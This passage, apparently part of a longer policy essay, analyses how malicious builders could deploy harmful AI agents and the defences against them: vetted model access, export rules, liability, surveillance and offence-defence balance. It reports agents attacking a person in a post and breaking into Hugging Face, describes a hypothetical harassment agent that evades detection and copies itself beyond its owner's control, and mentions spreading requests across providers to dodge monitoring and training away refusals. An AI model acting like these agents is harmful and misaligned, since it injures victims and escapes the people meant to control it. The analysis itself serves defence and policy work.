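Training data might instead make a model unwilling to pursue harmful goals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that the choice of data greatly affects what a model tends to do (its propensities) as well as what it can do. If so, O'Brien and colleagues may be too pessimistic about shaping behaviour this way. But an unwilling model still has the ability to plan, and fine-tuning can change a model's propensities, as emergent misalignment shows.

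Releasing only narrow models is the most convincing of these replies. A program that predicts protein shapes can't run a harassment campaign, and giving it that ability would amount to building a different model. But the restriction has to apply to the model's skills, not just its subject. A model sold only for programming may still be a very good general agent, since programming involves planning, using tools and correcting errors.

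A narrow model can also contain knowledge that a careful developer would filter out of a general one. The protein program can't plan, but it may contain such knowledge about biology. A malicious builder could connect it to an open-weight agent he has already downloaded, which would do the planning and query the protein program for the biology it lacks.

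## Limits on access, legal bans and responsibility

People with a capable open-weight model can usually train away its refusals, so it may be easier to stop them before they have everything they need. To run a harmful agent, they need a model, computers to run it on, accounts it can act through, and some money. Companies supply all of these, and governments can order companies to refuse these people. They also need time. Nobody can withhold that, but delaying them gives their victims a chance to prepare.

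### Vetted access to the strongest models

The surest way to keep a model from a malicious builder is not to release it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had no plans to release the model generally. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, so that they could repair their own systems, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* explains that a general release would require safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other company had yet developed.

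Withholding a model gives its developer a good deal of power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and that by June more than 200 companies and governments had it. An organisation that Anthropic turned down had to defend itself with weaker tools.

Governments can also refuse access. On 12 June 2026, the White House directed that no foreign national, inside or outside the United States, should use Anthropic's models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by pausing both models for all users, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). The company probably had no quick way to tell which customers were foreign nationals.

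Anthropic and OpenAI now vet people who want to use their models for advanced security work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October 2026, and the higher tiers have looser safeguards against hacking.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Work it allows** | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking suspected flaws | Authorised attacks on systems to test them | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
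| **Who can apply** | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| **Users per organisation** | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| **Target for a decision** | Two days | Two weeks | None, because the US government joins each review |

Individual applicants must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must give a business registration number, and those applying for the upper two tiers must also carry out background checks on their staff. No tier permits extortion or the mass destruction of data. Anthropic generally records what participants do so it can look for misuse.

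OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes the company as putting less emphasis on restricting what its models do and more on verifying who uses them. Individuals who join its programme, Daybreak, must prove their identity and register a physical security key that nobody can copy. This makes a login harder to steal or resell, because anyone using it needs the key itself. However, OpenAI had to withdraw access from some individuals after it found a technical fault in its verification process.

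These programmes probably let in very few people who want to cause a catastrophe. If one person in a million wants to, a programme with 10,000 users would have only about a 1% chance of including such a person, even if the vetting screened out nobody. Dishonest people are much more common, so a few fraudsters may well get in. An approved user could also do work for someone who would have failed the checks. Anthropic tries to prevent this by requiring separate approval for any work on behalf of customers and barring those customers from prompting the model themselves.

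The programmes also cover only hacking, so someone who wants an agent to ruin a former business partner can get one without applying.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Vetting keeps a capability from a malicious builder only until someone releases an open-weight model with the same capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026.

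The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, sometimes without meaning to, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how well a model would handle an unfamiliar task.

METR's estimate that time horizons double every 3.6 months allows a rough conversion from months to ability:

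open-weight horizon ≈ best public horizon ÷ 2^(lag in months / 3.6)

If the best closed model has a horizon of 27 hours, the best open model would have a horizon of about 12 hours with a lag of four months, 8 hours with a lag of six and a half months, and 4 hours with a lag of ten months. This assumes that open and closed models improve at the same rate. A builder who can't get any closed model would then still have an agent that can complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person 4 to 12 hours, which is enough for a good deal of crime.

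UK AISI treats the lag as preparation time, during which defenders with the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar models without safeguards. Withholding a model therefore mostly delays attackers, and the value of the delay depends on how much defenders fix in the meantime. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, it likewise predicted that such abilities would soon spread to less careful developers.

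Guest and colleagues recommend limits on releasing the weights of the most powerful models. These limits would bind developers in the countries that adopted them, but someone building a harmful agent could still download a model released elsewhere. American policy doesn't currently include such limits. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of some closed models, but according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, it leaves out open models, which nobody can withdraw after release.

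### Accounts and money

A builder who prefers a better, closed model needs an account with its provider, which can monitor what he does and ban him. A ban works much better when the provider knows who he is, because otherwise he could open another account the next day. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks that the company is introducing for a few uses, and an appeal for people who think it has banned them wrongly. A determined criminal could still pay someone else to pass the check.

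He could also divide his work among several companies, as the operator of the agent MJ Rathbun did. Suppose each provider investigates an account after ten suspicious requests, and a project needs 40. A single provider would investigate when the project was a quarter complete, but if the requests were spread evenly over five providers, each would see only eight. Providers could deal with this by sharing their suspicions, though one company's mistake might then lock an innocent person out of every good model.

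Most agents also need accounts with companies that don't sell AI, such as an email service, a social network or a bank. These companies can refuse an agent without knowing which model it uses. Banks are especially well placed to stop fraud, because a fraudster's agent has to collect its victims' money somewhere. Shavit and colleagues note that the authorities could find the person behind an agent by tracing who has access to its bank account. But an agent built for revenge doesn't need to collect money, and if it runs on its owner's computer, its running costs may be hard to distinguish from the rest of his electricity bill.

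### Chips and rented computing

Guest and colleagues want governments to keep malicious actors from accessing large clusters of computers, so that those actors can't develop very capable AI systems of their own. The United States has more influence over this access than other countries because American companies design most of the leading AI chips.

A new rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports, took effect on 19 November 2026. Earlier rules restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. BIS (2026) says the new rule is meant to stop this.

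The law firm Morrison Foerster explains the details in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, and linked data centres count together. Roughly,

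TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number processed

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to around 760 of them.

A malicious builder needs far fewer chips. A server with eight such chips can run many large open-weight models, so he could rent dozens of servers and stay below the threshold. The rule also depends on where a customer has its headquarters and how much computing it uses, regardless of what the customer does with it, so it doesn't limit how much a fraudster in Ohio can rent.

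The rule could still affect him indirectly. Chinese companies release many of the best open-weight models, and they may fall further behind if they lose access to foreign data centres. He would then have to use an older model for longer. On the other hand, the rule also abolished an export category for AI model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

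Governments could also require data centres to check who their customers are. Companies that want to export Nvidia's H200 chips to China already have to describe the buyer's procedures for preventing unauthorised remote use, and list remote users in certain countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Similar checks on everyone who rents AI chips would help the police identify the builder of a harmful agent after an attack. The checks would be less likely to prevent an attack, because renting a single server is too ordinary to attract attention.

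### Is it a crime to build a harmful agent?

In most places, building a harmful agent is not in itself a crime. Criminal law mainly punishes people for doing harm or attempting it. In England, for example, an attempt requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory". A man who writes a file telling an agent to torment his former business partner has probably committed no offence yet. Once the agent starts sending threats, he can be guilty of harassment, since using a machine is no defence.

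Some laws, however, ban making tools for particular crimes. Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to create a program intending that someone will use it for hacking, and its Fraud Act has a similar offence for articles made for use in fraud. The Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime also provides for countries to outlaw hacking tools. Under these laws, which predate such agents, someone who builds an agent to break into computers can be committing a crime before it runs.

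Texas has come closer to a ban aimed at AI itself. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system that intentionally aims to incite people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties, but the ban doesn't carry a prison sentence. It also may not cover an agent that hurts someone directly, because that isn't necessarily incitement.

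The European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also prohibits exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation to the same effect. The bans cover both selling and using such systems, so they can apply to someone who runs his own agent to manipulate pensioners out of their savings. The Act exempts purely personal, non-professional users from the duties of deployers, and a court might have to decide whether a private vendetta counts as personal use. Fines run to €35 million, or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover if that is higher. Fines of this size should worry companies, but regulators can't collect them from people they are unable to trace.

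China has rules specifically for human-like interactive AI, which its internet regulator first published in draft in December 2025. The draft covered services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. It required providers to make clear that users were talking to a machine, remind them to take a break after two hours, and have a person take over if a user threatened suicide. These duties protect users from the company that makes their companion, but the victims of a malicious builder are usually not users of his agent. The duties also fall on companies that offer a service to the public in China, so they don't cover an agent that someone runs privately to harass a stranger.

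Dennett made a broader proposal in a 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, *The Problem With Counterfeit People*. He wanted to outlaw making or distributing artificial people who pass as real, as countries do with counterfeit money. He thought that trust, and eventually democracy, would not survive if people could no longer tell whom they were talking to. AI companies would mark what their systems produce, an idea he modeled on the banknote pattern that stops many scanners and photocopiers from copying money. Anyone who removed the mark would face severe penalties.

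This would bind companies, people who remove the marks, and anyone who knowingly passes on the results. But marks in text are less durable than marks on banknotes, because a second model can reword a message and a builder with open weights can leave the marks out. Even a perfect mark would prevent only deception about whether someone is human. An AI agent wrote the post attacking Shambaugh, and the fact that it was an AI did not reduce the harm to him.

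*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues for stopping at an earlier point. It ranks systems by how much control the model has. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between paths, then decides how to use a tool, and then decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent can write and run its own code beyond limits that people set in advance. The paper argues that this last level should not be built, because an agent that can write any program can also override human control. Mitchell and her co-authors all work at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into the following year.

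The proposed ban has no legal force and would be difficult to turn into law. Companies already sell coding agents that write and run programs, so legality would depend on whether the limits around each agent were good enough. A malicious builder writes his own scaffold and can remove the limits in an afternoon. He may not need to, because an agent that only searches the web, writes emails and decides when to send the next one is one level of autonomy below what the ban covers. Mitchell and colleagues present human control mainly as protection against an agent's errors and misuse by third parties, but it is much less useful when the person in control intends harm.

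None of these measures reaches an anonymous builder unless someone first finds out who he is.

### Tying an agent to a person

Shavit and colleagues suggest giving each agent a unique identifier, like a business registration, that records who is responsible for it. They would keep the identifier optional in many situations to avoid unnecessary surveillance, but a bank or hospital could require one before dealing with an agent. The identifier might also record which model the agent uses and which data centre runs it, so that someone could shut the agent down in an emergency.

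The benefit comes from refusing agents that have no identifier, but a malicious builder could try to get around this in a few ways. He could steal or forge an identifier, and Shavit and colleagues expect many attempts, as there are with identity checks in finance. He could have the agent pretend to be a person, and to detect this a website would have to ask its human visitors for proof of identity too. Or he could choose a crime in which the victim has no chance to ask for an identifier, such as breaking into a computer.

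In a report on a workshop about agents, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that it is unclear what counts as one agent. If a program starts 50 copies of itself for an hour, the copies could need one identifier or 50. CSET expects that, without regulation, the services agents try to use will in effect set the standard.

### Who pays for the harm

Even when everyone's identity is known, several people may be able to blame one another. In an example from Shavit and colleagues, a user asks an agent to buy what he needs for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys him an expensive flight to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have withheld his card, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent. Shavit and colleagues argue that at least one person or company should be accountable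 for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes, so that someone has a reason to prevent it. They would also settle in advance how far people remain accountable after losing control of an agent, which would discourage people from building agents they couldn't stop.

Strict liability would go further by making someone pay for harm even if he took reasonable care. Under this rule, the operator of MJ Rathbun could not have defended himself by saying he never ordered the attack on Shambaugh. This is fair to victims, who usually can't see how an operator supervised his agent, and it gives careless operators a good reason to watch their agents.

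Civil liability does less to deter malicious builders. If a builder owns £20,000 and has a 10% chance of being identified, his expected loss in a civil court is at most £2,000, whether his agent does £50,000 of damage or £5 million. Prison can deter people who have little money to lose, but it also depends on catching them.

Lawmakers could instead make the companies that supply models liable, since they are easy to find and have money. Dennett wanted AI companies held responsible for any misuse of their products. This would encourage them to vet customers carefully. Developers of open-weight models can't vet users, so for them it would amount to a ban on releasing capable models. The European Union's new product liability directive is milder. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software, including AI, sold after 9 December 2026, but exempts free, open-source software supplied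 outside a business. A model is not defective merely because a criminal found it useful. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not harm to reputation.

A few writers have proposed making AI agents legal persons. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. CSET acknowledges that this idea is appealing when an agent does something its user couldn't have foreseen, because blaming the user then seems harsh.

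The main objection is that builders would use such agents to escape blame. *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), by Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, compares artificial persons with shell companies that people set up to absorb liability. A victim might win a lawsuit against the agent and then find that it owned nothing. A court also couldn't deter the agent with the threat of prison, and Dennett doubted an artificial agent's promises for a similar reason.

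Supporters reply that the law could require every agent to carry insurance. That would work for an accountant's agent, but a malicious builder wouldn't buy a policy. A better reply is that treating the agent as a legal person need not excuse anyone else. When a company commits fraud, prosecutors can charge its directors as well. The objection therefore succeeds against laws that make the agent responsible instead of its builder, but is much weaker against laws that hold both responsible. Still, if the builder remains fully responsible, the victim seems to gain little from also being able to sue an agent that has no money.

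### Surveillance

None of these measures covers someone who downloads a model, runs it at home and tells nobody. To stop him reliably, the authorities would have to notice what he was doing beforehand.

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom argued that if a technology let almost anyone destroy a city, states would need preventive policing good enough to intercept nearly everyone who began preparing to use it. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings continuously, and an officer reviews anything suspicious and can send help or the police. Bostrom recognised that a government could use such a system for oppression, and he did not recommend building it now. He thought it might be the lesser evil if the alternative were the end of civilisation.

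Bengio rejects the idea in his 2023 post because it would harm human rights and because he doubts it would prevent rogue AI. A government with that much political power and a centralised AI would probably focus on keeping its power, as authoritarian governments have before, and neglect the catastrophe it was supposed to prevent.

His objection is strong because a surveillance state would itself be a dangerous operator of AI. It would need very capable AI to watch everybody, and that AI would have to obey the state, which is the bad principal problem on the largest possible scale. The officials who ran it might also exempt themselves from being watched. Detection would be difficult too, because writing instructions for a harmful agent looks like any other office work, and a camera can recognise it less easily than someone mixing chemicals in a garage.

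Bostrom could answer that the situation he describes has no historical precedent, because a government that neglected its task would probably die along with everyone else, which gives rulers an unusually good reason to take the task seriously. But they would have an equally good reason to exaggerate the danger, and citizens under constant surveillance would find it hard to check how large the danger really was. Bengio would prefer to reduce the number of dangerous people by improving mental health care, education and living conditions. These improvements would be worth making anyway, but they would be slow and could not reach everyone.

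Lighter monitoring would track computers and transactions instead of people. Shavit and colleagues suggest that data centres keep a rough record of the agents they run, and that certain warning signs, such as a sudden influx of jobs from unknown accounts, trigger an automatic shutdown. Stock exchanges similarly halt trading when prices fall too quickly. CSET describes software that checks agents for large payments or unusually heavy use of computing power, as well as logs that investigators can read after an incident. It also suggests estimating how much internet traffic comes from agents, without inspecting each one.

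These measures work best against large or fast operations. Thousands of agents attacking companies from rented servers use a lot of computing power and contact many organisations, any of which might report them. One agent that writes a few messages a day about one man would not stand out. Logs might help more there, because the email services and websites the agent used could still have records that lead to its owner.

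This lighter monitoring has some of the same dangers as the heavier kind. Shavit and colleagues warn that people censor themselves when they know someone may read what they write, and that authoritarian governments could extend a safety system into a means of control. CSET adds that the police can demand stored records, hackers can steal them, and a company may be free to sell them. A provider can limit the damage by storing less, for example by recording which services an agent contacted but not what it wrote. In a harassment case, those records might be enough to find the agent's owner but not to prove what the owner told it to do.

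## Defending against harmful agents that have been built

Some builders will get past every safeguard, access limit and law. Their agents then have to succeed against the many people who want to stop them, many of whom also have AI. If those people nearly always stop the agents, premise 4 is false.

### Overcoming everyone else

In 2023 Bengio argued that someone could build a superhuman agent with a catastrophic goal, and that a catastrophe might follow. A common objection is that the agent would first have to overcome all the companies and governments that have very capable AI of their own and probably far more computing power than its builder. Such an agent would probably have defeated humanity in 2023, when people had nothing comparable to defend themselves with, but it will appear later, when they do.

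Someone who agrees with Bengio can fill in the missing step in several ways. Attack may be easier than defence, so that a moderately capable agent can do damage that only a much more capable system could prevent. Defenders may have no powerful AI to use because nobody knows how to build one they can trust. Responsible companies may agree to stop at some level of capability while a malicious builder continues past it. Or AI may improve so fast once it does its own research that a rogue agent appears when the world is hardly better prepared than it was in 2023. Any of these could be true, but each needs its own evidence. Someone who finds them all unlikely can accept premises 1 to 3 and still expect humanity to cope.

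An agreement to stop poses a particular problem for Bengio, whose proposal is roughly to stop at tools. If law-abiding people have only tools and criminals have agents, the defenders may have to work at human speed. Bengio and his co-authors conceded this when they wrote that humanity might need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself.

### Drexler's prepared world

The engineer Eric Drexler thought society could defend itself without such an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), he describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task such as translation or engineering design. He accepts that people could use the same technology to build systems that are "radically unsafe or serve abhorrent purposes". But he argues that services could also design and run defences, and that a world prepared in this way could withstand even superintelligent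 agents.

Drexler's argument depends on how we measure an agent's power. Bostrom defined an AI "superpower", in an area such as hacking or strategic planning, as an ability that substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. Drexler contrasts this with a "supercapability", an ability that is enormous by present standards. An agent that could break into any computer now in use would have a supercapability, but it would not have a superpower if the defenders' AI had already found and fixed the same weaknesses.

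He proposes four kinds of preparation:

1. AI systems compete to design attacks and defences. The simulations favour the attackers, so a defence that survives should have a margin of safety.
2. Society installs the successful defences before it needs them, and pays for more than the minimum.
3. Surveillance keeps track of the most that untrustworthy people and agents could physically do.
4. Security services use enough force or restriction to block those threats, and preferably no more.

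None of this requires anyone to solve alignment or to put one trusted agent in charge of the world. Drexler also notes that some operating systems already have mathematical proofs of security, so better hacking wouldn't always beat better defence. But such a proof covers only the properties it states, and someone who has the password can still reveal it.

Drexler calls his account an abstract sketch, and the surveillance in it is the hardest part to accept. He wants to monitor physical capabilities, which would probably be less intrusive than Bostrom's cameras around everyone's neck. But this would miss much, including an agent that persecutes one man from a laptop, since it needs no factory or laboratory. Drexler's argument is therefore about preventing a takeover and has little to do with ordinary crime.

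*Drexler on AI Risk*, a post on LessWrong, objects that Drexler's stable world needs several powers of roughly equal strength. If the United States reached superintelligence first and only it had the hardware to run the services, it could use them to dominate everyone else without much fear of being stopped. Even in a close race, each side might see an advantage in striking first. This objection is serious when the malicious builder is a government, but it matters much less for a cult or an angry individual, who is very unlikely to be ahead of everyone else.

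### Resilience

A society can also limit the damage from attacks it fails to block. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want many kinds of defence besides alignment. They write that "Resilience, the most neglected component today, must become central." *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines resilience as the capacity to adapt, and treats adaptation as a complement to changing what AI systems can do.

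For example, a bank might wait a day before sending a customer's first large payment to a stranger, and a hospital might keep copies of its records on a disk that isn't connected to any network. Neither measure makes a harmful agent less capable, but an agent that does everything its builder wanted may still achieve very little, because the customer can cancel the payment or the hospital can restore its files.

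Kapoor and his co-authors also believe that the speed of human and organisational change limits AI's effects more than its capabilities do. These limits hinder a fraudster's agent, which has to deal with slow banks and suspicious clerks, but they also hinder the defenders. Most defenders are large organisations that have to approve budgets and replace old equipment, while the fraudster can change his methods in an afternoon.

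Society may also be growing more fragile as it adopts AI. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, faster than people can safeguard against the risks. If a water company can no longer run its pumps without an AI system, attackers can also stop the pumps by disabling that system.

### The offence-defence balance

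The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Researchers often measure it by how much each side spends. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defence that cost $1 million, the balance is 3:1.

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) points out that this ratio can change when both sides spend more. For example, a wall along half a border is nearly useless because an army can go round it, so doubling the spending to wall off the whole border makes the defense far more than twice as good. This matters here because better AI acts like extra spending by both sides.

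They apply the idea to flaws in software. Let N be the number of flaws in a program, and let A and D be the numbers that the attacker and the defender each find by searching independently, neither of which can exceed N. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed:

usable flaws = A × (1 − D / N)

With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the averages are:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
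|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both search harder for flaws, attackers benefit at first, because the two sides tend to find different ones. Later the extra effort helps defenders, because they eventually find almost all of the flaws. So if AI keeps improving the search for both sides, security could well get worse before it gets better.

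The model leaves out some important factors. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defender. But programmers keep adding new code, and the defender wins in the long run only by finding flaws faster than programmers create them.

The hopeful result also assumes that companies will invest in security, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) stresses in its discussion of organisations that lag behind. In the example above, if attackers go from finding two flaws to eight while a small company still finds two, the number of usable flaws rises from 1.6 to 6.4.

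In some conflicts, defenders never start to gain as both sides scale up. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a ship that fires one interceptor at each incoming missile. If each interceptor works 90% of the time and the enemy fires ten missiles, one gets through on average. If both sides fire 100 times as many, 100 get through. The ship can't fill the whole sky with interceptors, so there are always gaps for missiles to get through, whereas a program can run out of flaws.

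Moving first is a separate advantage, which Garfinkel and Dafoe set aside to study spending. A malicious builder chooses the target and the date. But the defender can prepare beforehand, and when an attack takes only minutes, the outcome depends almost entirely on what the defender did in the months before.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people use "offense-defense balance" to mean many different things, including the cost of an attack, the damage it does and the temptation to launch one. Whichever side is ahead, the practical aim is to shift the balance towards defence, which is much easier in some fields than in others.

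### Software, disease and persuasion

Software is probably the best case for defenders, because a company can write one repair and send it to millions of machines. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) discusses the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that even publishing a program's code helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and programmers who know about them can fix them. An army, by contrast, keeps the location of its mines secret because it has little to learn from outsiders.

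Protection against a new pathogen can't be sent to every person the way a software update is sent to computers. Moderna designed a vaccine against Covid-19 within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, but British and American regulators didn't authorise the first vaccines until December. Testing and manufacturing took most of that time, and better AI would speed them up less than it would speed up design. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

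Some biological defences could be in place before an attack. Nielsen mentions wearable devices that would detect a threat and adjust the wearer's immune system, and buildings that keep germs out, though he calls both ideas speculative. He notes that high-containment laboratory space costs within a small multiple of San Francisco property, at very roughly $1,000 a square foot. Clean air would be more useful than a vaccine against an unexpected virus, because it would protect people before anyone had identified the virus.

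Mass persuasion is harder to judge. Garfinkel and Dafoe list phishing, in which an attacker tricks people into giving away information, among the cases that still need analysis. A false story has no single flaw to repair, and the people who believed it may never see the correction. Scott Shambaugh could publicly answer the agent that attacked him, but some readers still took the agent's side. A government could defend its citizens with equally persuasive agents, but it would then be running a propaganda campaign. Slower methods, such as teaching people to check sources, avoid this problem but give much less protection against a lie that spreads in a day.

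### Bounded and unbounded harm

Consider a defence that stops 99.9% of attempts. If malicious builders make 10,000 attempts, the number that succeed is on average

10,000 × 0.001 = 10

If ten attacks get past a defence and each sets a company back a week, the lost work is a nuisance that insurance could cover, but the same defence has failed catastrophically if each attack can kill millions of people.

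The harm in the first case is bounded, meaning that each success does a limited amount of damage from which other people can recover. The average number of successes is then a good guide to the total harm, and a better defence is worth buying only if it costs less than the damage it prevents. Harm is unbounded, for practical purposes, when one success can keep spreading or destroy the means of recovery. What matters then is the chance of any success at all. To keep that chance to 1% over 10,000 independent attempts, the defence would have to stop about 99.9999% of them:

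1 − 0.999999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01

It would have to fail a thousand times less often than the original defence. It would also be very hard to test, because measuring a failure rate of one in a million takes millions of realistic attacks.

The harm from fraud, blackmail and most hacking is bounded, though it can be severe for individual victims. An engineered pandemic could cause unbounded harm. In many cases in between, how far the harm spreads depends on how the victims have set up their systems. A break-in at a power company stays local if the company can disconnect the damaged part of its network, but if every power company runs the same software with the same flaw, one method of attack could cut power to a whole country. Resilience is valuable mostly because it can limit harm that would otherwise spread.

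The missing step in Bengio's argument therefore looks different for the two kinds of harm. An agent that steals money has to overcome only one careless person, and some will certainly succeed. An agent meant to end civilisation faces far more opposition, but its builder needs only one success.

### Lead time

Defenders of every kind need time to prepare. Their lead time is the period between a capability's first appearance in the best models and its spread to nearly everyone. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls such periods "adaptation buffers", according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*.

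Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why lead time exists and why it is temporary. Better chips and methods make any given level of performance cheaper, so more people can afford it over time. For example, training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But the same improvements let the biggest spenders train more capable systems, so they usually reach a dangerous capability first and can use it defensively before others have it.

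This advantage shrinks as performance on a task approaches a ceiling, because the leaders gain little from further spending while everyone else catches up. It disappears at once if a leading developer publishes its model's weights. Pilz and colleagues also warn that some fields, such as biotechnology, may favour attackers so heavily that even a superior model can't protect people from a weaker one.

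Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* concludes that trying to stop a capability from spreading is the wrong aim over any period longer than a couple of years. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* suggests that the period may be even shorter, since adversaries, especially states, can match the best models within months. It argues that testing models before release has some value because it could give defenders more time.

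A lead of a few months can be enough to protect software if everyone acts quickly. Suppose criminals get a capability six months after the leading companies do. A software maker uses its early access to find and fix a flaw in one month. A customer who installs the fix within another month is protected at least four months before criminals get the capability. A hospital that takes eight months to install it is exposed for three months after they do.

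Experience suggests that many organisations behave like the hospital. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to spread around the world and disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it saw in autumn 2026, which suggests that the defences work but many organisations may still not be using them.

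The companies that received Anthropic's Mythos Preview early used it to repair their systems, but they include some of the world's richest and most expert organisations. There is much less evidence that lead time helps a school or a small town's water supplier, unless somebody else does the work for them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes the present as a "narrow window" in which societies can still prepare while the threats from open-weight models are fairly limited. It recommends better detection and public awareness alongside continued efforts to govern the models.

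### Nielsen's doubts

Nielsen doubts that defence will keep up. AI may discover dangers ten or a hundred times faster than people have, which would reduce the lead time for responding to them when people need more of it. Responding to a new danger often requires a whole society to act together, and it can do so only as fast as its institutions allow.

He also doubts that markets will supply enough protection. They do so when the people who pay for safety would suffer without it. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in 50 years, partly because a crash quickly costs airlines and manufacturers a great deal. Markets do much worse when the harm comes late or falls on somebody else, as with asbestos and air pollution. Harmful agents mostly hurt people who never bought anything from the developer. By this reasoning, banks will probably protect their own money well, but victims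 of harassment will have to wait for legal protection.

Nielsen's greatest fear is that AI will discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple technologies that could end humanity. He considers this very likely, but acknowledges that informed people have very different intuitions about it. If he is right, hardly any defence that works after the attack begins would be good enough. But some recipes may require materials that are hard to get. Nielsen notes that outsiders have produced plausible designs for nuclear bombs, but can't build them because nuclear material is scarce and governments still control it fairly well. Defenders could guard a similar physical bottleneck for other dangers, unless the danger is made only of software.

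Guarding a bottleneck usually takes surveillance, and Nielsen accepts that this gives power to whoever does the watching. He hopes cryptography can help. For example, a company that makes DNA could check encrypted orders against a list of dangerous sequences, which would let it detect dangerous orders without learning about legitimate research. He doesn't think anyone yet knows how to make surveillance safe in general.

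### Arming the defenders

Giving everyone an agent as powerful as the attacker's is one possible defence, but victims could also use those agents to retaliate. Foundation for American Innovation's *Polluting the Agentic Commons* (2023) describes a hypothetical case in which a rejected lover tells an agent to terrorise his former girlfriend, avoid detection and copy itself. The agent threatens her by telephone, has food she is allergic to delivered to her home, and finds her again when she moves. He later regrets it but can't stop the copies, which are running on thousands of other people's computers. Eventually she downloads a harmful agent of her own to take revenge.

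Her agent would make things worse even if she meant only to defend herself. It would have to break into thousands of computers belonging to innocent people to destroy his agent, and it might still pursue him after he had given up. If every frightened person did the same, many more people would have access to dangerous agents, and some of them would later become attackers.

Professional defenders have a milder version of the same problem. Bengio and colleagues point out that tools for finding software weaknesses can also help criminals exploit them, so funding better defence may speed up attacks. A defensive agent can also go wrong without anyone misusing it, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did, and one with permission to attack intruders would have even more ways to go wrong.

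But defenders often don't need an agent like the attacker's. The woman in the story would be better off if her phone company blocked the calls, the shops checked with her before delivering, and the banks refused to issue new credit cards in her name. A non-agentic AI could help with much of this by recognising a synthetic voice or estimating the chance that an application is false. It could also find software flaws for people to repair.

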